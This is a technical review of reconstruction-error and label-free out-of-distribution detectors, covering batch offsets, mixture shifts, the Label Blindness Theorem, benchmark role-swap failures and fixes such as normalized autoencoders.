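When a score divides the residual by the input's distance from the mean, an offset can make inputs look more familiar. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-cancer classifiers, fits a 64-dimensional plane to network features of 1,500 images from one collection. For images from other sites it computes R², which is one minus the squared residual divided by the squared distance from the mean, and flags an image as out-of-distribution if its R² falls below the 5th percentile of held-out images from the first collection. An offset along the plane doesn't change the residual but usually increases the distance from the mean, so R² rises. In the worked example, an offset of length 3 along the plane would raise a typical R² from about 0.81 to about 0.96, and the shifted inputs would look more familiar than the reference data.

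### Detecting a batch and detecting an input

An offset of 0.1 off the plane is hard to detect from single inputs, because it raises the flag rate only from 5% to about 6%. It raises the mean score by 0.1² = 0.01. Scores of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 0.098, so the average of 1,000 of them has a standard error of 0.0031, and the rise is about three standard errors. A one-sided test on the average, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect the new batch about 94% of the time. Counting flags is less sensitive, because 1,000 inputs would produce about 62 flags instead of 50, an increase of less than two standard deviations.

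Averaging the residual vectors before squaring them works much better. The noise in the average of m inputs has variance v/m, while the offset stays the same length. With 36 inputs the noise's standard deviation shrinks to a sixth, so an offset of 0.1 has the same 89% chance of being detected as an offset of 0.6 in a single input. This works because the offset has the same direction in every input, and the squared length of each residual discards that direction.

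*Detecting Batch Heterogeneity via Likelihood Clustering* (2026) also found that a few dozen samples were enough to detect a batch effect, using a different method on resampled data from laboratory genetic tests. The method's power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was low below 15 samples and above 0.8 with 25 or 30.

Testing inputs in groups delays detection, because enough inputs have to arrive first. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which tests whether images have been altered to fool a classifier, suggests queuing single inputs until there are enough for a test, for example 50. MacGregor and Kourti describe charts that instead accumulate evidence with each new observation. These detect small, lasting shifts sooner than charts that use only the latest observation.

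### Inputs that share an offset

The standard error of 0.0031 describes variation between repeated draws from the same batch, not between ordinary batches. A user who treats it as the variation between batches will find a significant difference almost every time.

Suppose every batch has its own harmless offset, and each of the offset's 48 perpendicular coordinates is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical offset then has a length of about 0.35 and adds 0.12 to the mean score, but the amount added varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.024. The average scores of two ordinary batches of 1,000 inputs typically differ by about 0.035, more than six times what the noise within batches would produce. As a result, 1,000 inputs from a single batch estimate the average score over all batches only about as precisely as one input from each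 of 24 batches, and more inputs from the same batch could raise that number to no more than 25.

The same dependence weakens rules meant to suppress false alarms. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only when at least one statistic has exceeded its threshold in three consecutive readings. With independent normal readings and a 5% threshold on one statistic, the chance that three given consecutive readings all exceed it is 1 in 8,000. After an offset of 0.6 off the plane, the chance rises to about 72%, because all three readings carry the same offset. The rule filters out momentary noise, but a harmless change of instrument can trigger it as easily as a fault can.

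So to know how much scores vary between harmless sources, a user needs reference data from several of them. One way to use such data is to set a separate threshold for each subject.

### A changed mix of inputs

The average score of a batch can also rise when no input has moved. Suppose the reference data contain equal numbers of two kinds of cell. Type A has noise variance 0.01 and a mean score of 0.48, while type B is noisier, with variance 0.012 and a mean score of 0.576. The overall average is 0.528. A new batch with the same two types, but 80% of them type B, has an average of

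0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.576 = 0.557

The rise of 0.029 occurs even though each type has the same distribution as before. It is nearly three times the effect of the 0.1 offset and, for 1,000 inputs, almost eight standard errors.

A change in the mix of cell types can also hide a real shift. If 80% of the new batch is type A, the average score falls to 0.499. An offset of length 0.17 off the plane adds 0.029 to the mean score of both types, which brings the average back to 0.528. A test on the average score therefore does not detect the shift, even though every cell has moved.

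Such changes are common. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis of single-cell transcriptomic datasets* notes that the mix of cell subpopulations differs between batches, and that correction methods based on linear regression tend to overcorrect because they assume the mix is the same. Comparing cells only with others of the same type would separate the offset from the change in mix, but it requires knowing each cell's type.

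### Where the linear model stops being accurate

Real data rarely lie on a flat plane. On a curved manifold, the same offset can run along the surface at one point and straight off it at another. Suppose normal inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and a new batch moves everything 0.6 to the right. The point (1, 0) moves to (1.6, 0), where its squared distance from the circle is 0.36. The point (0, 1) moves to (0.6, 1), where its squared distance is only 0.028. Even with an ideal encoder, the detector would react to the new batch for some inputs and hardly at all for others. MacGregor and Kourti say that linear models are usually sufficient for monitoring fluctuations around one operating point, but that models used for prediction over a wide range of conditions may have to be nonlinear.

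Real offsets also depend on the input. An instrument that amplifies one feature by 10% turns (1, 1) into (1, 1.1) and (4, 4) into (4, 4.4). If normal inputs lie near the diagonal, the scores are 0.005 and 0.08, so the same miscalibration produces scores that differ by a factor of 16. In the four-point example, where every reference point scored 0.02, the smaller input would go undetected and the larger one would score four times as high as any reference point.

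Finally, the calculation assumes that the plane and the noise variance are known, but a user must estimate both. Tamura and Tsujita set their limits for 5% false alarms and then tested their models on 10,000 fresh readings from normal operation of the simulated plant. Several models with many components raised false alarms on about 40% of the readings, even though the source had not changed. Raising the limits to two or three times their original values brought the rate below 5%, but a higher limit makes small faults harder to detect.

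## Where labels enter, and what is lost without them

To detect unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error, someone has to choose the training inputs, set a threshold for the score, and test whether the detector works. Labels can enter at each of these steps. Researchers often describe the scores as label-free because the autoencoder trains on the inputs alone.

Three kinds of label matter here. A class label identifies what an input shows, such as the type of a blood cell. A domain or subject label records where the input came from, such as the microscope or the donor. An anomaly label marks whether the input is something the user wants to detect, such as a leukaemic cell. The table gives examples of how each kind could be used with a detector of abnormal blood cells.

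| Stage | Class labels | Domain or subject labels | Anomaly labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reference data | Include only certain cell types | Include only one donor | Remove known leukaemic cells |
| Training the representation | Train a classifier and use its features | Penalise features that reveal the donor | Raise the error on known leukaemic cells |
| Computing the score | Measure the distance to the nearest cell type | Subtract the donor's average score | Give more weight to directions in which leukaemic cells differ |
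| Setting the threshold | Set one for each cell type | Set one for each donor | Choose one that catches 95% of known leukaemic cells |
| Judging the result | Test on a cell type left out of training | Count false alarms for each donor | Compute the AUROC of leukaemic against healthy cells |

A detector that uses no labels in training, scoring or thresholding can still depend on them before and after those steps. Bouman and Heskes needed class labels to pick out the digits 4, 5 and 7 for training. Scoring one macaque's retinal cells against another's requires no cell-type labels, but it requires knowing which animal each cell came from. Some collections of machine sounds include domain labels.

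Anomaly labels are seldom used in training, because representative anomalies are hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026), which describes a detector for text, uses outlier exposure instead. The detector trains on the reference data and a large, varied collection of stand-ins for anomalies, and learns to give the stand-ins large distances. Thresholds can also be set without anomaly labels. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a study of systems that learn to act from a fixed record of past actions, sets its thresholds at a chosen percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training data.

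Evaluating a detector by AUROC requires labels even if training it did not, because the calculation depends on which test inputs are anomalies. Mistakes in those labels can greatly change the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted a class from the model's own training data as out-of-distribution (OOD). Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), mainstream work on OOD detection mostly aims to detect new classes. Researchers therefore often evaluate label-free detectors with class labels that were not used to train them.

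### The Label Blindness Theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that such a detector must fail under certain conditions. The proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which is the number of bits of information a gives about b. It is zero when a and b are independent.

Suppose a photograph of a face consists of two independent parts: x₁, who the person is, and x₂, the expression. Training without labels sets the network a substitute, or surrogate, task, and the correct answer y₁ depends only on x₁. For example, the network may have to tell four equally common people apart. It turns each photograph x into a code z. The theorem considers codes that are sufficient, which means that they keep everything the photograph reveals about y₁, and that minimise

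L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term penalizes keeping information about the photograph, the second rewards information that is useful for the task, and β sets the balance between them.

1. All sufficient codes keep the same information about the task, so the second term is the same for all of them. The best one is the one that keeps the least information about the photograph.
2. Telling four equally common people apart takes 2 bits, so no sufficient code can contain less.
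3. A code that also recorded which of two expressions the face shows would need a third bit and would do no better on the task. The best code therefore contains only the identity, and I(x₂; z) = 0.
4. Choosing the reference data by expression doesn't change this. If the user removes all angry faces, the four people remain equally common, and the task and its best code stay the same.
5. Angry faces therefore get the same codes, in the same proportions, as happy ones. Any score computed from the code alone has the same distribution for both, and its AUROC is 0.5.

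Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness. They extend the argument to real data, where two features are rarely exactly independent, using Fano's inequality. This standard result gives a minimum error rate when a code contains little information about the answer. With two equally likely answers, the error rate is at least 50% if the code contains no information about them, and at least about 32% if it contains a tenth of a bit.

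The theorem describes an ideal code. Yang and colleagues think this kind of compression applies generally to deep networks, but ordinary training does not explicitly penalize information in the code, so a real network may keep features that its task does not require. Their broader conclusion depends less on the code being ideal. Any code that compresses its inputs discards something, and a user may care about what is discarded, so no single detector trained without labels can work for every possible set of labels.

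They also prove that a finite random sample always leaves some chance that a new input will have a label missing from the sample. Real collections are worse in this respect. For example, disease images collected today cannot include a disease that first appears next year, however many images there are.

### Holding out a facial expression

The usual benchmarks take familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections, so a detector can succeed by using features unrelated to the labels. Yang and colleagues propose a harder test, Adjacent OOD detection. They take one labelled collection, set aside a random quarter of its classes as unfamiliar, and train on the rest. They repeat this three times with different splits.

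One collection contains about 36,000 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions, including anger, fear and happiness. The same face may appear in the familiar set with one expression and in the unfamiliar set with another. The other two collections cover 196 car models and 101 kinds of food.

As a baseline with class labels, they trained a classifier and treated an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence in its prediction was low. They compared it with two networks trained without labels. One, SimCLR, learns to give similar codes to two altered copies of an image, and the other learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. They also tested diffusion inpainting, which hides patches of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in with a generative network trained on the familiar images, and measures how much the result differs from the original. They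 also tested CLIPN, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web. The table gives the AUROC for both versions of inpainting and one version of each other method.

| Method | Class labels | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | Yes | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
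| Inpainting, perceptual distance | No | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| Inpainting, mean squared error | No | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| CLIPN, best version for cars and food | In captions | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

Apart from SimCLR on food, the methods without labels performed close to chance. A heat map of the SimCLR network's responses to a face showed no strong dependence on the regions that convey expression, such as the mouth and eyebrows. Yang and colleagues infer from the low scores that the codes contained little information about the labels. They did not measure this directly, so the results are consistent with the theorem but do not test its conditions.

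A method that needs no labels from its user may still rely on labels that other people wrote. CLIPN did well on cars and food because captions in its pretraining data often name the car model or the dish. By contrast, images with the word "angry" in the caption often show no face, and one shows a fist.

The classifier was better than the unlabelled methods but far from good. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar faces, it missed 88% of the new expressions, where guessing would miss 95%. The gap between SimCLR and the classifier was narrower on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes as different as airplanes and dogs, where SimCLR reached 0.776 and the classifier 0.853. With faces as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, SimCLR reached 0.997, so it distinguished these photographs from faces almost perfectly, even though it could barely distinguish new expressions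 from those in its training data.

### What the theorem means for reconstruction error

Yang and colleagues tested only one method that uses reconstruction, inpainting, and did not test an ordinary autoencoder. They argue that unsupervised methods fall under the theorem because each has a surrogate task. For an autoencoder, that task is to rebuild the input. If it had to do so perfectly, the answer to the task would be the whole input, so no part of the input would be independent of the answer.

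The theorem applies only to the code. A narrow bottleneck forces the network to discard some information, but that information goes into the residual, so the score can depend on a feature that the code lacks.

Suppose each face consists of three numbers. The first represents identity and has variance 4. The other two represent expression. In the reference data, the second number is 1 or −1 equally often, and the third is always 0. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only identity and reconstructs the expression as (0, 0). One with a two-number code also keeps the second number. The table gives the resulting scores.

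| Expression | Score, one-number code | Score, two-number code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (−1, 0), reference | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0), new | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 1), new | 1 | 1 |

The one-number code contains no information about expression, as in the theorem, yet the detector easily catches the new expression (3, 0). It misses (0, 1), whose residual has the same length as those of the reference faces but points in another direction. The Mahalanobis version of the score that Di Salvo and colleagues use would catch this expression, because reference residuals hardly vary in that direction. The two-number code contains the change to (3, 0), so the network reconstructs that expression perfectly and the detector misses it.

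So strict label blindness does not carry over to reconstruction error. An autoencoder can still miss a departure its user cares about, but this depends on where the departure lies relative to the learned manifold, not only on what the code contains. The inpainting results suggest that this often happens with real facial expressions. Changing an expression alters few pixels, and the detector has to find that change among differences in face, pose and lighting that may produce larger errors.

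### When class labels help

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares training with and without class labels. Its theory represents each reference image, and cropped, blurred or recoloured copies of it, as points in a graph. Two points have a strong link if they are likely to be copies of the same image, and labels add links between images of the same class. The network's codes approximate these links, and an unfamiliar image gets its code from its links to the reference images.

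Du and colleagues conclude that labels most help a straight boundary separate familiar from unfamiliar codes when the unfamiliar images resemble the reference images, and when the reference images have few links without labels but strong links to labelled images from the various classes. If the reference data are two breeds of cat, labels should help more in detecting a third breed than in detecting dogs, which the unlabelled codes may already separate from cats. The theorem compares upper limits on the error with and without labels, so it does not guarantee the same gap between the errors themselves.

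Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and then fitted the boundary using some of the unfamiliar images. Class labels raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 on CIFAR-10, whose images are similar to those in CIFAR-100. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was above 0.999 with or without labels. When they fitted the boundary with a separate collection of random images, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 percentage points, to 0.677, and by about 6 points on the less similar collections. Every boundary was fitted with examples of unfamiliar images, so the experiments measure how separable the codes are, not how well a detector would perform without anomaly labels.

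Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are much less optimistic about labels, arguing that a classifier learns to tell its own classes apart and that nothing in its training requires it to learn what distinguishes them from anything else. An unfamiliar input can produce familiar features, and a familiar but ambiguous input can produce an uncertain prediction. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and a Mahalanobis score on the features had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

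To find out how much of the failure came from the features and how much from the score, they fitted a linear classifier to features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This oracle uses anomaly labels, which ordinary detectors don't have. On a difficult test with everyday photographs, its error stayed above 5% even with features from the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Selecting the feature directions most useful for one unfamiliar collection improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but could make it worse on other collections. Without examples of the anomalies, a user would not know which directions to select.

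These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. A network trained with class labels learns the features that separate the reference classes, which helps it detect a new class that differs in the same features. A classifier of facial expressions has to respond to the mouth and eyebrows, and a new expression differs there too. But a classifier that separates cats from airplanes and trucks need not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it may not recognize a dog as new.

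Training on class labels can also remove information about the source of the data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that an ideal classifier trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical image, keeps no information about the domain. The argument mirrors the Label Blindness Theorem, with class as the task and domain as the information that training discards. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a geometric explanation of the extreme case, in which the features of reference data with C classes vary in only C − 1 directions and a change of domain has no effect in the others. This loss of information is harmful when the aim is to reject images of the wrong kind, but welcome when the change is a nuisance, such as a new scanner.

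### Reconstructing a classifier's features

Engineers have also tried combining class labels with reconstruction error. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that an autoencoder wastes its capacity on image details irrelevant to detection. Zhou's network reconstructs the output of a trained classifier's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises what matters for the class, instead of pixels.

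Reconstructing a classifier's features instead of pixels alone made detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data and crops of indoor and outdoor scenes as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell from 0.700 with pixels to 0.075 with features. Unfamiliar images usually had lower errors than familiar ones. Classifiers tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images, and a short vector usually has a small reconstruction error. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector raised the AUROC to 0.981. Zhou's complete method also compresses the features into class scores, using the class labels again in training, and combines the reconstruction errors with the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Its AUROC was 0.990.

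Zhou calls the method unsupervised because it uses no unfamiliar examples, but class labels shape both the features and the code. To make the code more compact, Zhou trained the classifiers without the usual penalty on large weights, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72% for one of the two network designs.

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) keeps the autoencoder on pixels and trains it separately from the classifier. It passes both the image and its reconstruction through the classifier, measures the distance between the two sets of features, and adds the distance from the image's features to the nearest class. With a standard pretrained classifier on CIFAR-10, the class distance alone had an average AUROC of 0.902 over nine unfamiliar collections, the reconstruction part alone 0.754, and the sum 0.908. The gain is clearer at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar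 images, where the sum missed 37.6% of unfamiliar ones and the class distance alone missed 46.3%.

The autoencoder reconstructed simple images well even when they were unfamiliar. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate each image's complexity from how well a compression program shrinks it, and halve the reconstruction part for images of ordinary complexity. This and a small adjustment to the input raised the average AUROC to 0.934. But on CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, the complete method reached only 0.792, while the classifier's plain confidence reached 0.878.

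Later methods also work on features but take them from other sources. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, need neither an autoencoder nor the training data. They compute the class-relevant directions from the classifier's weights, project a new input's features onto them, and use the reconstruction error as the score, so the class labels enter only through the weights. Di Salvo and colleagues need no class labels from the user because they train their autoencoder on the features of a large pretrained model.

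*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a reason for this change. A Mahalanobis score on a classifier's features detected faces with an AUROC of 0.772 when the classifier was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 0.282 when it was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Diffusion models trained on features from pretrained networks did not have this problem. However, features from DINOv2, a widely used pretrained model, hardly change when an image is corrupted, so the distance to the nearest training images is a poor sign of corruption.

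Reconstruction error is still used, usually alongside a second signal. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) found that a diffusion model may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as, or better than, familiar ones. They add a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are, which also requires no labels, and report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest earlier methods.

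### Which differences matter

A label-free score can indicate that an input differs from the reference data in some way the model captures. For reconstruction error, that means a difference the decoder cannot reproduce. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading the error as a calibrated probability that the input is abnormal, and a better model of the reference data would not make it one.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values have mean 2 and the same spread. A model that describes the familiar values perfectly scores each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher scores to larger values and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC. But if the unfamiliar values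 had a mean of −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. The wrong model is therefore a better choice only if the direction of the change is known in advance.

The same limit applies when two changes occur together and, as with the X-rays of children, one user wants to detect a change that another wants to ignore. Suppose a radiologist uses a score to find lesions, and a technician uses the same score to find a miscalibrated scanner. If a scan with a lesion scores higher than a healthy scan from the miscalibrated scanner in 30% of pairs, the AUROC for separating the two kinds of scan is 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.7 for the technician. The two values always add up to 1, so no improvement in label-free training can raise both.

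Choosing between them requires information about what the user wants. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a very small amount of labelled data, but leave open how much is enough. Anomaly labels also help mainly with anomalies like the labelled ones. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

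## Controlled experiments on images and simulated data

To test a detector, researchers need inputs known to be unfamiliar. The easiest way to get them is to train the autoencoder on one public dataset, then score held-out examples from it together with examples from another. For instance, the reference data may be CIFAR-10 and the outliers SVHN, a dataset of small photographs of house numbers. A common variation uses a single dataset, with one class (say, the digit 2) as the reference data and the other classes as outliers. In a simulation, researchers can also introduce a fault at a chosen moment.

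This design makes it clear which inputs are outliers, so failures are easy to interpret. Yoon and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on labelled examples separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly. If an autoencoder can't tell them apart, the problem is in the autoencoder or its score. Researchers can also swap the two collections and retrain, a check that has exposed some of the worst failures.

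### Failures after swapping the roles

In *Bayesian Autoencoders*, Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020) trained autoencoders on four collections and used squared reconstruction error as the score. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to a code of 100. FashionMNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Reference data | Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
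| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 0.978 |
| MNIST digits | FashionMNIST | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.038 |

In the last row, an image of a house number had a lower reconstruction error than a photograph of the familiar kind in about 96% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would fix this result but make detection fail in the other three.

Yong and colleagues also tried Bayesian autoencoders, which use several sets of weights that fit the reference data instead of one. Disagreement between their reconstructions can serve as another sign of unfamiliarity. With five networks trained from different random starts, the average error still gave an AUROC of 0.039, and the disagreement gave 0.151. The reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals, and Yong and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to copy their inputs.

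The choice of error measure matters too. Several researchers had reported that models trained on clothing rated digits as more familiar than clothing. Yong and colleagues traced this to a measure called binary cross-entropy, which charges a pixel of value x with reconstruction y

−x log y − (1 − x) log(1 − y)

Under cross-entropy, a perfectly reconstructed black pixel (x = 0) adds nothing to the error, but a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) adds 0.69. MNIST images are mostly black, so they get low scores. With this measure, the AUROC for clothing against digits was 0.230 instead of 0.978. Changing the measure did not solve the problem for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where cross-entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.601.

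Physicists found a similar asymmetry in simulated collisions. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision. Most jets come from light quarks or gluons, but a fast top quark decays into three quarks, so its jet typically has three cores. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, turned simulated jets into images of 40 by 40 pixels and trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 of them. They report that the AUROCs for the two directions differ by 0.55 and add up to 1.28, which implies an AUROC of about 0.915 for finding top jets among ordinary ones and about 0.365 for the reverse.

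Training on top jets lowered the error on top jets and raised it on ordinary ones, but top jets still had the higher error. The squared error came mostly from the few brightest pixels, so after about 100 passes through the data, the network reconstructed the four brightest pixels very well but left out most of the dimmer ones. Its error therefore grew with the number of non-zero pixels, and top jets have more of them.

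Finke and colleagues gave dim pixels more weight by replacing each pixel value with its fourth root, which turns 0.0001 into 0.1 and leaves 1 unchanged. This brought the two AUROCs to about 0.745 and 0.685. But the improvement in finding ordinary jets came mainly from pixel counts. Flagging the jets with the fewest non-zero pixels worked at least as well as any of their autoencoders trained on top jets. They recommend testing every detector with the normal and anomalous data swapped, since success on one type of anomaly may reflect a bias that happens to help. Such a bias can still be useful for finding only anomalies that are more complex than the reference data.

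### Simple inputs are easy to reconstruct

Both failures occur because a network can reconstruct a simple input well without having seen anything like it. Suppose a network's code stores the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels, and its decoder outputs each average twice. The textured strip (2, 4, 7, 3) becomes (3, 3, 5, 5), with a squared error of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The smooth strip (5, 5, 6, 6) has an error of 0, even if all the reference data are textured. Training on photographs favours codes of this kind, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and their averages carry most of the variation.

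The effect can be strong in the linear model of a change of source. In the example with 50 features and a two-dimensional plane, the noise variance was 0.01. If outliers have a noise variance of 0.008, their mean score falls from 0.48 to 0.384, and they score higher than normal inputs only about 22% of the time.

Other kinds of models have the same bias. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) credits Nalisnick and colleagues with first showing it in models that estimate how probable an image is. These models often rated SVHN images as more probable than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. Serrà and colleagues then identified complexity, measured by compression, as the main cause. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) extends the finding to newer models. Every model tested ranked images with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas as the most probable,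 even after training on a single image.

The bias also affects familiar images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compared several scores for CIFAR-10 test images with each image's PNG file size, and all except the paper's new score depended strongly on file size. A threshold on such a score will flag busy but normal photographs more often than plain ones.

### The width of the bottleneck

When an autoencoder copies unfamiliar inputs too well, a narrower bottleneck may help, and for handwritten digits it often does. Denouden and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each digit, with codes of 2 to 798 numbers. With the digit 2 as reference, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.900 for four-number codes and 0.696 for 64-number codes. But the best width ranged from 2 to 16 depending on the digit, and for the digit 1 every width gave about 0.998. They found the best widths by testing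 on the other digits, which a user without known anomalies couldn't do.

Removing the bottleneck can help on photographs. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, added skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, these raised the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.686 to 0.816. For clothing against digits, they lowered it from 0.986 to 0.912. On eight tabular datasets, they raised the average from 0.819 to 0.872.

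Widening the code without skip connections hardly changed the result on CIFAR-10 (0.692 instead of 0.686). The image networks had a layer of 100 units just before the code, so they stayed narrow at that point even with a wider code. Yong and Brintrup conclude that networks without a bottleneck do not necessarily learn to copy, and suggest that random batches, the training algorithm and penalties on the weights prevent copying. The rest of the architecture made a much larger difference than skip connections did. Their ordinary autoencoder with a bottleneck reached 0.686 on the same pair for which Yong, Pearce and Brintrup's had reached 0.038.

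### Adding the position of the code

Some unfamiliar inputs lie near the learned manifold but far along it from the reference data. Denouden and colleagues catch these by adding the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the average reference code:

novelty(x) = α · D(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x)

Here D is that distance and ℓ is the reconstruction error. The weights α and β are one divided by the standard deviation of each quantity on held-out reference data, so that neither quantity dominates. The formula uses no anomaly labels. In the four-point example, where the codes were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the input (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is about 87 standard deviations from the mean.

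The table gives the AUROC with the digit 2 as reference and the other nine digits as outliers.

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error alone | With the distance added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

The addition makes the choice of code width matter less between 4 and 64 numbers. It helped for eight of the ten digits even at the best width for reconstruction error. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 with a two-number code.

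The method assumes that the reference codes form one cloud around their mean. If they form two tight clusters at −3 and 3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, so every normal input is at distance 1 and an outlier midway between the clusters is at distance 0. Denouden and colleagues used one digit at a time as reference data and left the case of several classes for later work.

### Normalized autoencoders

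Yoon and colleagues change the training instead of the score. They turn the reconstruction error s(x) into a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the sum of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training maximises the probability of the reference data.

Suppose only three inputs are possible, T is 1, and the network has an error of 0 on a digit, 0 on a black image and 3 on a shirt. The three exponentials are 1, 1 and 0.05, so the digit has probability 1/2.05, or 0.49. Raising the error on the black image to 3 increases the digit's probability to 0.91, so training now favours that change.

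Nobody can compute Ω for real images, but training requires only an estimate of how Ω changes with the weights. Each training step lowers the average reconstruction error on reference inputs and raises it on samples drawn from p. To draw a sample, the algorithm repeatedly moves a point in the direction that lowers its reconstruction error and adds a little random noise. Unfamiliar inputs that the network reconstructs well tend to appear among these samples, and training then raises their error.

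Sampling is the weak point because the algorithm can run only a limited number of steps. If it starts from reference inputs, it may never reach a distant region of low error, and that region will remain after training. Yoon and colleagues instead start from points on the learned manifold, where errors are usually low. In their illustrations, the resulting network was much less likely to reconstruct outliers than an ordinary autoencoder with the same layers.

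The method's training is numerically unstable and can still produce a network that reconstructs outliers, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). The training objective is the difference between two average errors, which can be zero even when the samples are far from the reference data. The collaboration, which runs a particle detector at CERN, therefore minimises the Wasserstein distance between samples and reference data. This is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For reference points at 0 and 1 and samples at 0 and 5, it is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

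The CMS Collaboration tested the method on simulated semivisible jets, which are hypothetical sprays of ordinary and invisible dark-matter particles. Finke and colleagues had noted that an autoencoder biased towards complex jets could not flag jets of this general type. An ordinary autoencoder failed the test because it reconstructed the outliers. The new method separated a wide range of simulated signals from the background without being trained on examples of them.

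### Pushing reconstructions away from perturbed inputs

A simpler way to find regions that the network should not reconstruct is to make them from the reference data. Yamaç and colleagues add a perturbation e to a normal input x and pass the result, x + e, through the network. If r is the reconstruction, the extra training term is

‖r − x‖ + max(0, α‖e‖ − ‖r − (x + e)‖)

The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input until the distance between them is at least α times the length of the perturbation. With α = 0, only the first part remains, and the network becomes a denoising autoencoder.

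This term addresses join blindness, the reconstruction of mixtures of normal groups. In the example of the machine with two modes, a linear network and a ReLU network both reconstructed all normal readings perfectly. If the normal reading (2, 0, 0) is perturbed to (2, 1, 0), with α = 1, the linear network returns (2, 1, 0), which adds a loss of 1 from the pull and 1 from the push. The ReLU network returns (1, 0, 0), which adds a loss of 1 from the pull and none from the push. Training therefore favours the network that keeps the two modes separate, but only where the perturbations reach. Yamaç and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the perturbed inputs sampled in training.

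On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the push-pull term alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Training a second autoencoder on the codes of the first with the same term raised it to 0.909, and adding a penalty that keeps most code numbers near zero, together with hiding parts of the input, raised it to 0.929. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time as reference, the two-stage method averaged 0.717, against 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The point at which to stop training was chosen on a validation set that contained anomalies, so these results depend on anomaly labels.

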